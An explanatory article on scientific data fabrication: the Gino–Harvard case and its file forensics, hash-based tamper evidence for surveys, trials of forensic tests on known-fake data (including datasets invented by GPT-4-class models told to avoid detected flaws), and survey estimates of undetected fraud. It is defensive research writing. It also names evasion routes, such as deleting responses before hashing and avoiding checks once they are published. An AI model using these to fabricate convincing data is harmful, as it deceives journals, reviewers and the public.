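Harvard's investigators concluded that Gino had committed misconduct, and Harvard asked journals to retract the papers. In one request, quoted by The Harvard Crimson, Harvard called the 2012 study "invalid due to alteration of the data". Gino sued Harvard and the three bloggers in 2023. A judge dismissed her claims against the bloggers in 2024, and Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025.

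In a counterclaim reported by Poets&Quants (2025), Harvard accused Gino of submitting a falsified file to make it seem that her research assistant had sent her altered data. Gino had announced in October 2023 that she had found the correct dataset for the 2012 study and that it matched the published results. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) summarises a report on this file by Julian Ackert, a computer expert Harvard had hired. Harvard had copied Gino's work laptop in 2021 and 2024. The 2021 copy had a file with the same name in the same folder, but different contents.

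The file's dates also conflicted. The date stored inside it showed that it was last saved on 23 September 2023, but the laptop's operating system gave 17 July 2010. Saving an Excel file updates both dates, so the operating system's date should not be the older one. Ackert concluded that somebody had set the operating system's date back by hand. The laptop's log showed that a USB drive was connected on 23 September 2023 and that the file replaced the existing one 18 seconds later.

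By Ackert's account of July 2010, the research assistant also had little opportunity to alter the data. She emailed Gino the data on a Friday, and Gino saved the file on Saturday evening. By Sunday afternoon Gino had sent her co-authors results from a version with 101 participants instead of 98 and many changed values. When the assistant sent the data again nine days later, the data still had none of these anomalies.

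Gino swore in an affidavit that neither she nor anyone acting for her had created a backdated file. She said the file was genuine and that she had found it in the summer of 2023 among materials from her former office. Ackert was working for one side, and by the end of November 2026 no jury had considered his evidence.

On 2 November 2026, Judge Myong Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's claims, which removed the need for a trial (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). He upheld Harvard's power to revoke her tenure. He found that no reasonable jury could conclude that Harvard had acted dishonestly, without a reasonable basis or against its own procedures (Chen, 2026, *Federal Judge Sides With Harvard, Ends Francesca Gino's Tenure Lawsuit*). This finding does not establish that Gino fabricated data, because a university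 can have a reasonable basis for a mistaken conclusion.

Gino has objected to that standard. Later in November she asked the judge to reconsider her breach-of-contract claim. *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling in Harvard Lawsuit* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) reports that her lawyers argued that neither side had proposed the standard, and cited a Massachusetts decision that allows independent review of an employer's reasons when the contract does not require deference. If she succeeds, a court may have to examine the evidence of fabrication more directly.

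### What suspects say, and what it lets others check

A fabricator's safest reply is that the data no longer exist. Schön had deleted nearly all his files, and Förster said he had thrown out his questionnaires when he moved office, so neither reply gave investigators anything new to examine. This reply works only if nobody else held a copy. A researcher who claims to have used an online platform or a survey firm is also claiming that another organisation has records.

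Blaming an assistant gives investigators a witness, who may have her own emails and files. When Carlisle queried repeated sequences of numbers in one trial, the authors told him that an uncredited medical student had made the data up for them. That may have been true, but they had conceded the fabrication, and the only question left was who was responsible. Gino also suggested that a research assistant had made honest errors while cleaning the data for the 2020 study. An honest error such as reversing the seven-point scale could easily change a hundred rows, but it would have turned 1s into 7s, and most of the altered 1s had become 2s. It is also hard to see why cleaning would raise ratings in one group, lower them in another and leave the control group's unchanged.

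LaCour admitted that his claims about his funding and about paying voters were false. The foundations he had named and thousands of voters could easily have disproved those claims. He continued to defend the ratings, for which he was the only source.

A new document gives investigators the most to check, because its dates, its user name and its history on every computer that held it all have to fit the story. Stapel faced the same problem when he had to describe schools where no study had taken place. If Ackert is right about the file on Gino's laptop, whoever made it changed one date and overlooked another.

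None of these replies proves guilt. Honest researchers lose files too, and some do have careless assistants or find old documents in a former office. But an honest researcher is more likely than a fabricator to have another record that supports the explanation.

### Making survey data tamper-evident

Investigators could resolve many such disputes if someone other than the researcher had recorded what the data looked like at the start. In *Data-NoMAD*, Gordon, Samii and Su (2025) propose a way to do this for online surveys. Their web application uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short code, in this case 64 characters long. Changing a single answer produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the data.

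When a survey closes, the researcher uses Data-NoMAD to download the answers directly from the survey platform. The application calculates a hash for each column, stores the hashes with the survey's identification number, and keeps no copy of the answers. Later, anyone can upload the published dataset, and the application lists any added, deleted or altered columns. In one example, a researcher removes the participants' names, as he should, but also changes one participant's favourite colour from green to brown. Data-NoMAD reports a missing name column and an altered colour column. A single hash of the whole file would be less useful, because removing the names would change it too.

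If Harvard's account of the 2020 study is right, somebody altered the data after it left Qualtrics, and a hash taken the day the survey closed would have exposed the alterations. The hash would also have shown whether Gino was right to suggest that the Qualtrics file was the altered one, because it could match only one of the two versions.

Data-NoMAD can't detect everything that happens before it calculates the hashes. Gordon and colleagues imagine a survey of 100 people in which 67 percent of one group and 77 percent of another say they will vote, a difference with a p-value of 0.26. Changing four answers lowers the p-value to 0.047, and deleting seven responses that weaken the difference lowers it to 0.038. Data-NoMAD can recover the original answers if someone edits them on the platform, and Qualtrics marks any rows that a researcher imports. But both supported platforms let an administrator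 delete responses permanently without leaving a log. A researcher could delete the seven responses before Data-NoMAD calculates the hashes, and the published data would still match. Gordon and colleagues call this the biggest remaining vulnerability and think only the platforms can fix it.

Data-NoMAD is also voluntary, so a fabricator can skip it until journals or readers expect it. But unlike after-the-fact checks, the method can be published without showing people how to evade it. Gordon and colleagues point out that Broockman's report showed future fabricators that they should preserve the cluster of ratings at 50. Anyone who has read about calcChain knows to post a plain text file, which has no such record.

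A hash also can't show that the answers came from real participants. Data-NoMAD can add a coded version of each respondent's internet address, which makes it harder for one person to answer many times from the same connection. But Stapel once filled in a questionnaire himself. If he had filled in a hundred online, each from a different connection, Data-NoMAD would have correctly certified the file as unaltered, even though all the answers were his.

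## Trials of the methods on data known to be fake

Researchers can't tell from exposed frauds how often a forensic test fails, because nobody can count the fabricated datasets that passed it. They have therefore tried the tests on data they knew or had strong reason to believe were fake. Many invented studies could be identified by their unusually large effects, but digit tests and searches for too many high p-values did little better than guessing. A fabricator who learns what the examiners look for is much harder to catch. When one team instructed an AI model to avoid the flaws they had found in its earlier fake datasets, four of its next twelve passed as authentic.

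### Invented patients in a depression trial

A drug trial usually collects data at many clinics, called sites, so a dishonest site has to produce numbers that resemble those from the others. *Using statistical techniques to detect fraud* (O'Kelly, 2004) describes an experiment on whether a statistician could find such sites. Three physicians invented scores on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, which clinicians use to rate depression, for patients at three sites. The experimenters mixed these with scores from 18 genuine sites and did not tell the statistician which sites were fake or how many.

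The statistician looked for unusual means and unusual correlations. Depressed patients who sleep badly often eat badly too, for example, and a physician inventing scores may forget this. The search flagged one of the three fake sites and one genuine site. This is only weak evidence that the method works, because someone who picked two of the 21 sites at random would have hit at least one fake site 27 percent of the time.

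Some genuine sites also had means or correlations unusually far from or close to the average. O'Kelly suggested running such checks early in a trial to decide which sites to monitor, retrain or audit first. A false positive would then lead to an unnecessary visit, which is much less serious than an accusation of fraud.

### Psychologists who invented data on request

Chris Hartgerink, a Dutch researcher, had worked as an assistant to Diederik Stapel without suspecting fraud. He later ran two much larger trials, reported in *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues, 2019) and in his doctoral thesis, *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science* (Hartgerink, 2020). Some critics thought it unethical to ask scientists to fabricate data. Hartgerink replied that little was known about how fabricators work, and that the exposed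 cases were a biased sample.

The first trial concerned anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just heard. In the classic experiment, people who were first asked whether African countries made up more or less than 10 percent of the United Nations estimated the share at 25 percent on average. Those first asked about 65 percent gave an average estimate of 45 percent.

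Hartgerink and his colleagues emailed 1,000 psychologists in 2016, and 39 of them invented results for four anchoring studies, on questions such as the height of Mount Everest. Each psychologist made up means and standard deviations for men and women who had heard a high or a low number, with 25 people in each group. The results had to show an effect of anchoring but no effect of sex. A spreadsheet ran the statistical tests as the psychologists typed and showed a checkmark when the numbers gave the required result. They knew the researchers would examine their numbers statistically, but not how. Most received a $30 gift card, and the three whose data were hardest to detect could win another $50.

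For comparison, the team used results from 36 laboratories that had run the same four studies in a large replication project. They assumed these results were genuine because many people had shared the work and nobody had much to gain from faking data.

In the second trial, 28 researchers, nearly all from Dutch universities, invented data for the Stroop task. People doing this task name the colour in which a word is printed, and they take longer if the word names a different colour, such as "red" printed in green. For each of 25 imaginary people, the researchers made up a mean response time and an SD for matching words and for conflicting words. They had as much time as they wanted, and were then interviewed about how they did it. Nineteen used a random number generator. Some started from real public data, including some from the replication project, because they thought this would make their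 fakes harder to detect. The team running the trial compared the fabricated data with genuine data from 21 laboratories.

Each test's score in the table is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen fake dataset as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect test would score 1.

| Sign of fabrication | Anchoring | Stroop |
|---|---|---|
| Effects too large | 0.73–0.76 | 0.98 |
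| SDs too alike | 0.76–0.83 | 1.00 |
| Unusual relations among means and SDs | – | 0.55–0.83 |
| Too many high p-values | 0.50–0.52 | – |
| Uneven final digits | – | 0.38–0.51 |
| Departure from Benford's law | – | 0.02–0.55 |

The participants tended to invent effects that were too large. In the anchoring studies, the typical correlation between the number people heard and their estimate was 0.89 in the fake data and 0.66 in the genuine data. Squared, these correlations mean that the number explained 79 percent of the variation in estimates in the fake data and 44 percent in the genuine data. In each of the four studies, more than half of the invented effects were larger than the effect from any of the 36 laboratories. In the Stroop trial, only three of the 28 invented effects were within the genuine range. Stapel had noticed and corrected the same mistake in his first invented dataset.

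The test for high p-values, which suggest that groups are too alike, is similar to the one John Carlisle used on Yoshitaka Fujii's trials. When Hartgerink and his colleagues applied it to the supposed differences between men and women, it flagged 12 of the 39 fake datasets and 6 of the 36 genuine ones. Most participants had evidently not made the groups too alike, possibly in part because they could see these p-values on the spreadsheet and adjust them. Hartgerink contrasts this with Jens Förster's papers, in which the control groups were suspiciously close to the midpoint of the other two groups. An author would not see that pattern in the usual results of a statistical test.

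The results for similar SDs depended heavily on how the researchers ran the test. Their original plan assumed that answers to all the questions varied equally, although one question was about miles and another about the number of babies born in a day. Under this assumption, one version of the test flagged none of the 75 datasets and another flagged all of them. After seeing this, they allowed the spread to differ between questions and between the high and low numbers, and the test then flagged 9 fake datasets and no genuine ones. But this was one of 28 versions they tried, so some of the improvement could be luck. The Stroop trial is better evidence because they used the anchoring results to choose which version to run, and that version ranked every fake dataset as more suspicious than every genuine one.

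Even then, an investigator could not have used the test to identify the fake datasets without genuine ones for comparison. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, it flagged all 49 Stroop datasets, genuine and fake. Its p-values were unreliable because it assumes that everyone's response times are equally variable, which is untrue of real people. The fake datasets stood out only because their SDs were more alike than those in the genuine data. An investigator would need genuine data on the same task, and for a new research question there may not be any. Published studies are a poor substitute. Journals prefer striking results, so published effects tend to be exaggerated, and inflated fake effects look more normal beside them.

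Digit tests performed badly for a different reason. Hardly anyone responds in under 50 milliseconds, and few people take longer than 2,000, so response times cover too narrow a range to follow Benford's law. The invented means covered a wider range and followed the law more closely than the genuine ones. The Benford test therefore nearly always ranked the genuine data as more suspicious, and it scored only 0.02 to 0.04 on the means, far worse than guessing. Final digits were no more uneven in the fake data than in the real data.

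Using a random number generator didn't consistently make fabricated data harder to detect. In the anchoring trial, detection based on effect sizes scored 0.60 on average for the 11 people who had used a generator and 0.80 for the 28 who had not, but the groups were small and the participants had chosen their own methods. In the Stroop trial, generators made no consistent difference. A generator adds chance variation around whatever mean and spread the user chooses, so it can't correct an effect that is too large.

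These trials probably underestimate what a determined fabricator could do. The participants had no career at stake and did not know which tests they would face. But they had access to real data from the same tasks and could aim for a specific, well-known effect, which many fabricators cannot do.

### Retracted papers

Crone tested the methods on published papers. He started with 82 articles in psychology journals that Retraction Watch's database listed as retracted for fabrication or falsification. He found the full text of 77 and excluded seven on other subjects, such as finance. For comparison, he collected 366 similar articles, from the same journal and year where possible.

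He measured each effect as the gap between two means divided by the standard deviation. For the charity table discussed earlier, this is 0.9 divided by about 1.25, or 0.72. The median effect was 0.95 in the retracted papers and 0.57 in the comparison papers. Hartgerink's trials showed the same pattern, but here the authors had presented their results as genuine.

Crone could compare 36 of the retracted papers individually with their comparison papers. In 19 of them, the effects were significantly larger, so the method missed almost half. He did not run this test on the comparison papers, so it's unclear how often the test would flag an honest paper. The test also treated all the effects in a paper as independent, but they are often related, which could produce more false positives than the usual 5 percent.

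The difference in effect sizes may also result partly from how people detect fraud. The committees that investigated Stapel treated very large effects as a sign of fabrication, and his retractions make up an unknown but probably large part of Crone's sample. If investigators are more likely to catch authors who report large effects, retracted papers will have large effects even if undetected fabrications do not.

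Arithmetic checks did not separate the retracted papers from the others. In the retracted papers, 98.0 percent of means passed the GRIM test, which checks whether a mean is possible for the number of people, compared with 98.5 percent in the others. For GRIMMER, which also checks standard deviations, the figures were 97.6 and 98.5 percent.

Crone warns that he often had to estimate group sizes because the papers did not report them. If a study divided 50 people into four groups, for example, he assumed 12 in each. He thought wrong estimates might have hidden some errors. But a wrong group size usually makes a correct mean look impossible, so poor estimates should have produced many failures. The high pass rates suggest that most of his estimates were right, or that many groups were so large that almost any mean would pass. In the second case, the test had little chance of finding anything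 in either set of papers.

The retracted papers also contained fewer reporting errors. The program statcheck flagged 5.9 percent of their p-values as inconsistent with the other reported figures, compared with 9.3 percent in the comparison papers. The rates of errors that changed whether a result was significant were 0.9 and 1.8 percent, respectively. Crone suggests that fabricators may report their results more carefully to avoid suspicion. A simpler explanation is that many of them invented a data file and analysed it with ordinary software.

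Crone thinks very clean reporting might be a subtle hint of fabrication, but it is a weak one. Among papers that statcheck could read, 44 percent of the retracted ones had no mismatches between their p-values and test statistics, compared with 34 percent of the others. If 2 percent of papers were fabricated, finding no mismatches would raise the probability that a paper was fabricated to only about 2.6 percent.

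### The wording of fraudulent papers

A fabricator has to describe a study as well as invent its results, so some researchers have looked for signs of fraud in the writing. In 2016 David Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock compared nearly 250 fraudulent papers with a similar number of genuine ones. The fraudulent papers were harder to read and contained more jargon, more abstract language, more causal words such as "because", and fewer positive words. Markowitz and Hancock called this combination obfuscation and suggested it made false claims harder to check.

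In October 2026, Markowitz repeated the study in *Retractions Revisited* with 800 fraudulent papers, mostly from biomedicine, and 800 unretracted papers from the same journals and years. Two AI models read 16,663 retraction notices to identify the fraud cases, and a third settled their disagreements. The fraudulent papers again scored higher for obfuscation, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation. One of the five features reversed, with the fraudulent papers now easier to read. Markowitz speculates that this may be because paper mills, which sell ready-made papers, write in a simple, formulaic style.

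He also offers a new explanation for the other differences. Fraudulent papers contained fewer adjectives, which statistically accounted for 86 percent of the difference in obfuscation. People who describe an event that did not happen have fewer details to draw on, so their writing may be vague even if they weren't trying to hide anything.

Half of the papers were fraudulent, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Using the five features, 60.7 percent of papers were classified correctly, compared with 71.6 percent for a model using more than 100 language features. The larger model correctly identified 75 percent of the fraudulent papers but also flagged 32 percent of the genuine ones. Markowitz says that this is not accurate enough to detect fraud in new papers. A fabricator who knew about these features could also easily avoid them by rewriting the paper without changing any of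 the data.

### Fabricators who know the tests

Hartgerink acknowledged that a fabricator could use his study to keep checking invented data until nothing looked suspicious. He favoured publishing the methods anyway, arguing that if they were secret, a fabricator might still find a way around them, and fewer people could investigate a suspicious dataset.

Researchers have tried this kind of evasion with AI. In 2023 the Italian eye specialists Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare used GPT-4, one of OpenAI's language models, to invent a clinical trial of two kinds of corneal transplant. They gave the data to Matthias Wjst, who describes his examination in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* He listed seven flaws:

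- No value was missing for any patient.
- Some entries for patients' eyes made no sense.
- Some first names did not match the patient's recorded sex.
- Ages were oddly distributed, with many patients aged exactly 17.
- Operations took place at weekends, although this surgery is not urgent.
- Sharpness of vision had only five different values.
- The second and third digits of some measurements were uneven.

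The name and weekend checks require only some idea of what happens in a hospital, not statistics. Wjst also pointed out that a trial like this would have no entry in a public registry and no backup data to show an investigating committee.

He then joined Taloni and others in a more demanding trial, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025). In November 2024 they had GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, produce 12 datasets for three fictional studies of eye treatments. They checked patients' personal details, final digits, correlations between measurements and the shape of each distribution, and looked for extreme values and clinically unrealistic records. Of 304 tests, 103 (34 percent) found signs of fabrication. The problems included mismatched names, first visits at weekends, wrongly calculated ages and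 almost no correlation between measurements that should have been linked.

The team then customised the model with instructions to avoid these flaws, and used it to make 12 more datasets. This time only 14 of the 304 tests (4.6 percent) found anything. Four of the datasets passed as authentic. The other eight still had problems, such as suspiciously shaped distributions.

Genuine data would fail some of these tests too. Each dataset faced about 25 tests. Suppose that every test flags honest data 5 percent of the time and that the tests are independent. Twelve honest datasets would then produce about 15 flags between them, and the chance that any one of them passed everything would be

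$$0.95^{25}\approx 0.28$$

Under these assumptions, about three of twelve honest datasets would pass. The improved fakes, with 14 flags and four passes, did about as well. But honest data should almost never fail some of the checks, such as whether patients' ages are correct, so genuine data may get fewer flags than these assumptions imply.

The trial also favoured the fabricator, because the improved datasets were checked with the same kinds of test that the team had used to improve them. An examiner with different tests might have caught all 12. The results are therefore most relevant to a journal that applies a fixed, published set of checks. The trial used a 2024 model, and a current one might need less help.

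In March 2026, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, tried to detect invented tables of results in research on language software. They had GPT-4o write 976 complete papers with made-up results, and compared them with 1,012 recent papers by human authors on similar topics. The fakes were fairly convincing. Three doctoral students in computer science judged 50 tables, half of them fake, and scored 0.66 on the scale used for Hartgerink's trials, where guessing scores 0.5.

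TAB-AUDIT measures how well the numbers in a table fit its headings. A language model gives a probability to each word or digit, based on what comes before it. If these probabilities are *p₁* to *pₙ*, the perplexity of the sequence is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

which is high when the sequence is surprising. If the model gave every digit a probability of one in ten, for example, the perplexity would be 10. The program calculates this separately for the digits and for the text of the headings and row labels. In fake tables the text was usually ordinary, but the digits were more surprising in comparison. The program combines this with simpler signs. Fake tables repeated values more often, and their columns rose or fell more steadily. Genuine tables had less regular numbers with a wider range of decimal places.

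Huang and colleagues trained the program on some of the GPT-4o papers and set its threshold to flag about 5 percent of human papers. It caught 93.3 percent of the GPT-4o papers outside its training set, but only 21.8 percent of 197 papers by GPT-5.2, a later model. It flagged 5.4 percent of the human papers in both tests.

Nobody had told GPT-5.2 to evade the program. Its invented numbers may have been more realistic than GPT-4o's, or they may only have differed in ways the program had not learned. Either way, people who screen papers will often encounter data from models newer than the ones they used to train the program.

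The program also learned to separate papers by AI from papers by humans, which is not quite the same as separating fabricated results from genuine ones. So the trial can't show how well the program would detect a table invented by a human, or how often it would flag an honest researcher who used AI to write up real results. The program takes the median of each measurement across a paper's tables, so one invented table among several genuine ones could easily go unnoticed. Huang and colleagues recommend it only for deciding which papers a person should examine first.

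### What a flag means when fabrication is rare

About half of the datasets in Hartgerink's trials were fake. In the published literature the share is presumably much lower, which greatly reduces what a flag can tell an investigator. Suppose that 2 percent of papers are fabricated and that a test catches half of these while flagging 5 percent of honest papers. Among 10,000 papers, 200 are fabricated and the test catches 100. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 honest papers. The probability that a flagged paper is fabricated is then

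$$\frac{0.02\times 0.5}{0.02\times 0.5+0.98\times 0.05}=\frac{100}{590}\approx 0.17$$

About five out of six flagged papers would therefore be honest. Catching more fabricated papers would help only a little. Hartgerink points out that if a test caught every one and still flagged 5 percent of honest papers, only 29 percent of the flagged papers would be fabricated. Reducing false positives would help more. If a test caught half of the fabricated papers and flagged 1 percent of honest ones, about half of the flagged papers would be fabricated.

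The next table applies the same calculation to the trial results, assuming that 2 percent of papers or sites are fake and that the catch rates and false positive rates would be the same outside the trials.

| Trial | Fakes caught | Genuine flagged | Share of flagged that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Kelly, depression scores | 33% | 5.6% | 11% |
| Markowitz, wording | 75% | 32% | 5% |
| Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 93% | 5.4% | 26% |
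| Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 22% | 5.4% | 8% |

Hartgerink's best test on the anchoring studies is not in the table because it flagged none of the 36 genuine datasets. If it never flagged genuine data, every flagged paper would be fabricated. But a test that flags 8 percent of genuine datasets would still pass 36 in a row about 5 percent of the time. With that error rate and the 23 percent of fakes that it caught, only about 6 percent of flagged papers would be fabricated. The trial was too small to rule out either possibility, and whether anyone should use the test for screening depends on which is correct.

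Combining tests can reduce false positives. If two independent tests each caught half of the fabricated papers and flagged 5 percent of honest ones, about two-thirds of the papers that failed both would be fabricated. But only a quarter of the fabricated papers would fail both. Tests are often not independent, since one odd feature of an honest dataset can cause it to fail both. In Hartgerink's anchoring trial, combining tests worked less well than the best single test, because the weaker tests mostly added noise.

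The same test, which catches half of fakes and flags 5 percent of honest data, is much more useful when there are other reasons for suspicion. If reports from students have already made fabrication as likely as not, failing it raises the probability of fabrication to 91 percent. Hartgerink therefore recommends using the better tests in formal investigations, together with other evidence. For screening, he would use them only to select papers for a closer look, preferably by someone who does not know what the first test found.

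Passing the test is weak evidence of honesty. With the figures from the first example, it lowers the probability of fabrication only from 2 percent to about 1 percent. If half of all fabricators prepared well enough for the test to flag them no more often than honest authors, it would catch about 28 percent of fabricated papers instead of 50 percent, and only one in ten flagged papers would be fabricated.

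## How much fabrication goes undetected

About 2 percent of scientists admit in surveys that they have fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once. Only about a dozen cases a year come to light in the United States and the Netherlands combined. These figures suggest that investigators catch roughly 6 percent of the people responsible. The estimate is very rough and combines people who changed one number with people who invented whole studies. It also can't show how likely a careful fabricator is to be caught, because the known cases are those in which concealment failed.

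### What the known cases leave out

Suppose there are 200 careless fabricators and 800 careful ones, and investigators catch half of the careless ones and 1 percent of the careful ones. The known cases would then consist of 100 careless fabricators and 8 careful ones. Anyone who studied them would conclude that more than 90 percent of fabricators are careless, when the true figure is 20 percent. If there were 8,000 careful fabricators and investigators caught only one in a thousand, the known cases would look the same, so studying them in more detail would not reveal which situation was the real one.

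Some features of the famous cases may be the reason people noticed them. Many of these researchers published a great deal. Yoshitaka Fujii is one example, and *Integrity and trust in anesthesiology research* describes another Japanese anaesthetist, Hironobu Ueshima, in whose work investigators found fabrication, falsification or improper authorship in 142 articles. Suppose that each invented paper has an independent 2 percent chance of exposing its author. Someone who publishes one will probably escape, but for someone who publishes 150, the chance of exposure is

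$$1-0.98^{150}\approx 0.95$$

One discovery also tends to lead to others, because it prompts people to re-examine everything the author has published, as *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* points out. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, observes that people who commit misconduct have usually done so more than once. But repeat offenders have more chances to get caught, so this may be true only of the known cases.

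Spectacular claims attract attention too, as Jan Hendrik Schön's superconductors and Michael LaCour's survey did. An invented study with an unsurprising answer to a minor question might attract none. Copied data were the decisive clue in several cases, so fabricators who generated fresh numbers are probably underrepresented among known cases. Luck also helped expose fabrication, as with Schön's duplicated curves. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of statistical methods in psychology, warns that the frauds it describes might never have come out if particular people had not noticed anomalies and risked pursuing them.

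### What scientists admit

Surveys avoid this selection by asking scientists directly. Fanelli combined seven surveys in which between 0.3 and 4.9 percent of respondents admitted fabricating, falsifying or modifying data at least once. The weighted average was 1.97 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval (a range that allows for sampling error) of 0.86 to 4.45 percent. In the four surveys that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification", the average was 1.06 percent. Scientists were more likely to admit modifying results to improve the outcome than to admit reporting results they knew to be untrue.

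A newer survey of 70 university teachers in eastern Uganda shows how much wording can matter. According to *Prevalence and factors associated with research misconduct among faculty*, only one said yes when asked whether they had ever falsified data. But seven said they had changed data before or after analysis, and six said they had decided whether to exclude data after seeing how this would affect the results. Counting everyone who admitted such a practice raised the falsification rate from 1.4 to 20 percent. One person admitted fabricating data, and six were unsure whether they had.

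Other surveys have produced higher figures than Fanelli's. Pooling surveys published up to 2020 gives an admission rate of 2.9 percent, although that figure also includes plagiarism. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* cites a survey of researchers at Chinese hospitals in which 7.37 percent admitted fabricating data.

Most writers assume such figures are too low. Nazarovets (2026) attributes systematic under-reporting to fear of consequences and the wish to look good. Fabricators may also be less likely to return the questionnaire. In one group of American trainees that Fanelli describes, 4.9 percent said they had modified results, but 81 percent said they would be willing to select, omit or fabricate data to win a grant or publish a paper. The gap does not prove that many were lying, because willingness to omit data is a much weaker admission than having invented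 it.

Fanelli thinks it very unlikely that scientists would confess to misconduct they had not committed. But some might do so by accident, and when the behaviour is rare, a few mistakes can substantially inflate the measured rate. If 2 percent of respondents have fabricated data and one in a hundred of the others ticks the wrong box, the survey will show about 3 percent. Respondents may also count a legitimate correction as modifying data.

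Surveys that ask about colleagues give much higher figures. In the 12 surveys that Fanelli combined, an average of 14 percent of scientists knew of a colleague who had fabricated, falsified or modified data. But ten people in a department may all know about the same case. When one team surveyed only one researcher per department and asked about the previous three years, the figure was 5.2 percent. Respondents can also misjudge what they see. In one survey, 24 percent of the cases respondents described did not meet the federal definition of misconduct.

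All these figures describe people rather than papers. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, complain that researchers often confuse how many people use a questionable practice with how often it is used. If every scientist wrote 50 papers and 2 percent of scientists fabricated one of theirs, only 0.04 percent of papers would be fabricated. If a test caught half of these and also flagged 5 percent of honest papers, more than 99 percent of the papers it flagged would be honest.

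### How randomised response protects a respondent

Randomised response is a way of asking sensitive questions so that no individual answer amounts to a confession. In the version Fanelli describes, each person secretly tosses a coin. Anyone who gets heads marks "yes" whatever the truth is, and anyone who gets tails answers honestly.

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 researchers have fabricated data. About 500 will get heads and mark "yes". Among the 500 who get tails, about 20 will have fabricated data and will also mark "yes", for a total of 520. The people running the survey know how often coins land heads, so they can calculate the share who have fabricated data:

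$$2\times(\text{share who mark "yes"})-1=2\times 0.52-1=0.04$$

But they can't tell who the 40 are. Of the 520 people who marked "yes", only about one in 13 has fabricated data, so an employer who obtained the answers would learn little about any of them.

The method makes it safer to answer honestly, but the estimate is sensitive to people who don't follow the instructions. Some innocent people may refuse to mark "yes" after getting heads because it feels like a confession. If one in twenty innocent people who get heads does this, the estimate in the example falls from 4 percent to an impossible −0.8 percent. If one in twenty innocent people who get tails misunderstands the instructions and marks "yes", the estimate rises to 8.8 percent.

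Coin tosses also add chance variation, so surveys of this kind need many respondents. Fanelli mentions a survey of 94 economists in which those who tossed coins admitted no more than those who answered directly. Even if all 94 had tossed coins, the standard error would have been about 10 percentage points, so the comparison can't show whether the extra protection made people more honest.

The largest survey to use randomised response for fabrication was Dutch. For *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) emailed 63,778 addresses through a market research company, and 6,813 eligible researchers completed the questionnaire. In the previous three years, an estimated 4.3 percent had fabricated data, 4.2 percent had falsified research materials, data or results, and 8.3 percent had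 done at least one of the two. That 8.3 percent is about four times Fanelli's average, although Fanelli's surveys mostly covered longer periods.

Randomised response may have encouraged more honest answers, as Gopalakrishna and colleagues suggest, but the higher figures could also come from misunderstood instructions or from who chose to reply. The response rate was 21 percent at the institutions where they could calculate it. If the rate among the 79 percent who did not reply was 2 percent, for example, the overall rate would be 3.3 percent instead of 8.3 percent.

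The figures for individual fields are too imprecise to compare. Among arts and humanities scholars, the estimates were 0.7 percent for fabrication, 6.1 percent for falsification and 8.4 percent for at least one of the two. The true combined rate can't be higher than the sum of the separate rates, which is 6.8 percent here, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong.

Gopalakrishna and colleagues also found less misconduct among researchers who thought reviewers were likely to detect questionable practices. They suggest that reviewers may help prevent fraud. But committing fraud could also lower a researcher's expectation of being caught, because someone who has published invented data has seen reviewers miss it.

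### Admissions compared with discoveries

In a 2016 research proposal, Hartgerink and colleagues set the 2 percent who admit misconduct against the number of discoveries. They put the number of researchers in the United States and the Netherlands at about 300,000, and the number of cases discovered there at about a dozen a year. Two percent of 300,000 is 6,000 people. If careers last 30 years and discoveries continue at the same rate, 360 people will be exposed in that time:

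$$\frac{12\times 30}{0.02\times 300{,}000}=\frac{360}{6{,}000}=6\%$$

The result depends heavily on the choice of survey. The third row of the table uses Fanelli's most cautious estimate, from mailed surveys that asked people about their own "fabrication" or "falsification". The last row assumes that the Dutch rate applies to both countries.

| Admission rate | People responsible | Discoveries | Share discovered |
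|---|---|---|---|
| Fanelli, all wordings: 2% | 6,000 | 360 in 30 years | 6% |
| Fanelli, strict wording: 1.06% | 3,180 | 360 in 30 years | 11% |
| Fanelli, most cautious: 0.64% | 1,920 | 360 in 30 years | 19% |
| Gopalakrishna and colleagues: 8.3% in three years | 24,900 | 36 in 3 years | 0.1% |

Hartgerink and colleagues cite no source for the dozen discoveries a year, and it is unclear what they count as a discovery. Universities may deal with some cases without publishing anything, which would make the true share discovered larger. On the other hand, many survey respondents still have much of their careers ahead of them. If 4 percent eventually fabricate or falsify data, that share falls to 3 percent.

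The calculation also treats everyone who admits misconduct as equally likely to get caught. Suppose only 600 of the 6,000 are serial fabricators and all 360 discoveries come from this group. Investigators would then catch 60 percent of serial fabricators and none of the others. The 6 percent figure is therefore consistent with a high risk of getting caught for someone like Diederik Stapel and almost no risk for someone who alters one dataset.

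Many cases escape even though somebody suspects them. In the survey of one researcher per department, respondents had reported 24 percent of the misconduct they suspected, which included plagiarism, and other people had reported another 33 percent. As far as the respondents knew, nobody had reported the remaining 43 percent. Fabricators who escape this way may do so more because a colleague stayed silent than because they prepared carefully.

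### Checks that do not wait for suspicion

Investigators who check everyone's work don't have to rely on confessions or suspicions. Fanelli reports that routine audits by the US Food and Drug Administration between 1977 and 1990 led to findings of serious misconduct against 2 percent of clinical investigators. Hartgerink and Wicherts write that *The Journal of Cell Biology* examines the images in every paper it is about to publish. Of the papers that passed peer review, the journal has rejected about 1 percent because of manipulated images.

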